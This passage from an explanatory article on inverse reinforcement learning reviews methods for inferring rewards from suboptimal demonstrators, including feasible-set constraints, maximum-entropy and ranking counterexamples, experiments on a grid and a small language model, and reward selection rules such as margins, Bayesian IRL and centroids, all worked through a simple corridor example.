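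To avoid nearly uniform rewards, the paper uses a rule that selects, from the rewards satisfying the constraints, the one that most separates the demonstrators' average return from that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. If the baseline chooses its action by coin toss in both states of the corridor, the rule correctly puts all the reward at Goal. The constraints alone also allowed the reward for staying at Start.

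#### Where likelihood and ranking go wrong

The paper compares its approach with maximum-entropy IRL and with methods that learn from rankings. It proves that each can make a large error even when the first bound is arbitrarily small.

The example for maximum entropy has one state and two actions, and a₁ is the better action. One good demonstrator chooses a₁ 99% of the time and has a declared level of 0.01. Three bad demonstrators always choose a₂ and have a declared level of 1, which excludes no rewards. Under every reward consistent with these levels, a₂ is better than a₁ by at most about 0.01. But maximum-entropy IRL, fitted to all four demonstrators together with an inverse temperature β of 1 for each, gives all the reward to a₂. Assuming more noise in the bad demonstrators would help, but the proof shows that enough of them can still outweigh the good one as long as their β is positive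 and fixed in advance.

The ranking example has three actions. The learner receives correct rankings: a₁ beats a₃, and two demonstrations consisting mostly of a₂ also beat a₃. The best fit still gives all the reward to a₂, because a₂ appears in more of the winning demonstrations. The example is rather unfair to ranking methods, because the feasible-set method receives a declared level of zero for the demonstrator who chooses a₁, while the ranking method never receives a comparison between a₁ and the a₂ demonstrations.

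#### The experiments

The first experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the route to a goal. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, and the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each knows only one portal, and no two know the same one. Every demonstrator provides 100 recordings of 40 steps each. The table gives the optimal policy's gap under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, and lower is better.

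| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The one-portal version is more interesting because no demonstrator in it is close to optimal, yet their combined knowledge still leads to a good reward. However, these results are for the single reward that the baseline rule selected, while the theorems cover the worst surviving reward. Maximum entropy also had no baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the constraints.

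The second experiment trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each problem needs one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment tests whether the model scores the correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool.

Using the feasible-set method, the model was right 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect from a method that learns to favour the frequent "unknown". The experiment measured only these scores and didn't train a new policy on the learned reward, so it can't show whether the reward would pass the retraining test.

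#### If the declared levels are wrong

All the paper's guarantees assume that the declared levels are high enough to keep the rewards the observer is looking for. Suppose a demonstrator walks to Road and stops there, and the declared level is 0.05. If all the reward is at Goal, the demonstrator's true gap is 0.81, so the constraint excludes the true reward. It keeps a reward given only for staying at Road.

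This cannot be detected from the constraints, because the surviving set is never empty. The uniform reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so it satisfies any set of declared levels. Declaring very high levels is safe but uninformative, since a level of 1 excludes nothing. The bound based on complementary demonstrators also requires levels accurate to within δ.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* acknowledges that the levels may be unknown and suggests starting with mild values, then lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. This is reasonable engineering, but good validation needs some independent evidence about what counts as good behaviour. Both experiments use a level of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so they don't test how much declaring the wrong level matters.

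Comparisons between demonstrators can provide some of the missing evidence. If the observer knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least 0.05, the uniform reward is ruled out because it would rate them equally. Contradictory claims can rule out every reward, which at least shows that something is wrong.

### Combining different kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues call one data source no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that the first can't distinguish are also indistinguishable to the second. Neither source meets this condition when each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. They prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

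Demonstrations and comparisons can rule out different rewards. If a demonstrator is soft-optimal, their behaviour differs between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2), because larger rewards lead to fewer mistakes, but shaping doesn't change it. If a person compares short pieces of trajectories without error, their answers are the same for both rewards, because doubling every reward changes no comparison. Some shaping does change their answers. For example, of the four rewards for the noisy demonstrator, one gives 1 per step at Goal and another gives −1, so asking the person whether one step at Goal is better than nothing would rule out one of the two.

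By contrast, an observer who already knows a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's exact policy learns nothing new from an optimal demonstrator with the same reward in the same environment, because the first demonstrator's most frequent actions are already the optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues caution that most data sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment. They consider data from several environments more promising.

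### Rules for choosing among the survivors

If more than one reward fits the evidence, an observer who needs a single reward has to choose. Rolland and colleagues list several popular selection methods, including margins and Bayesian inference, and note that none is guaranteed to find the true reward.

#### Large margins and few rewards

Ng and Russell's rule prefers rewards that make departures from the demonstrated policy costly. It adds up the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the best alternative in each state, then subtracts a penalty λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. This λ has nothing to do with the entropy weight. In the corridor, adding the two inequalities from the Ng–Russell condition gives the total margin, so the rule maximises

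−r_Start − 0.9·r_Road + 1.9·r_Goal − λ(|r_Start| + |r_Road| + |r_Goal|),

with every reward between −1 and 1.

| Penalty λ | Selected reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.9 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| between 0.9 and 1 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| between 1 and 1.9 | (0, 0, 1) |
| above 1.9 | (0, 0, 0) |

Ng and Russell suggest using the largest penalty that doesn't reduce every reward to zero. In this example, that selects the true reward, (0, 0, 1). But a demonstrator with the reward (−2, −1, 0) also always goes, so the rule would wrongly select (0, 0, 1) for them. The rule works when goals are sparse and mistakes greatly reduce reward, but the behaviour doesn't show whether either is true.

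#### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. It multiplies each reward's prior, its probability before the observer sees the data, by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward, then rescales the products to get the posterior. The method assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

Suppose the observer considers (0, 0, 1), (−2, −1, 0) and the zero reward equally likely, with β = 1, and then sees ten runs straight to Goal. The posterior probabilities are 12%, 88% and 0.01%. The data almost eliminate the zero reward, which no test of exact optimality can do. They also favour (−2, −1, 0) over the true reward, (0, 0, 1), because hesitating at Start loses more reward under (−2, −1, 0), so the model gives mistakes a lower probability. If the demonstrator is more careful than β = 1 implies, the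 observer is wrong to favour (−2, −1, 0) for this reason.

The prior matters most where the data can't distinguish between rewards. Each recording is just as probable under the true reward as under its shaped copy, so observing recordings never changes the two rewards' relative probabilities. An observer who starts out thinking one is ten times likelier than the other will still think so after a million recordings.

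#### The centre of the set

Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the reward centroid, which is the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Since returns are linear in the reward, the best policy for this average reward also has the highest average return across the candidates. This is a sensible compromise if the observer has no reason to favour any candidate, but the average depends on which rewards the observer includes and with what weights.

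A simple version in the corridor averages all consistent state rewards between −1 and 1 with equal weight, which gives about (−0.29, −0.24, 0.50). An agent with this reward walks to Goal even if it can quit for an exit worth zero. If the observer instead thinks of rewards as penalties and allows only values between −1 and 0, the average is about (−0.64, −0.62, −0.25), and an agent with that reward quits at once. Both averages are strictly consistent with always going, and they rank all policies in the original corridor in the same order.
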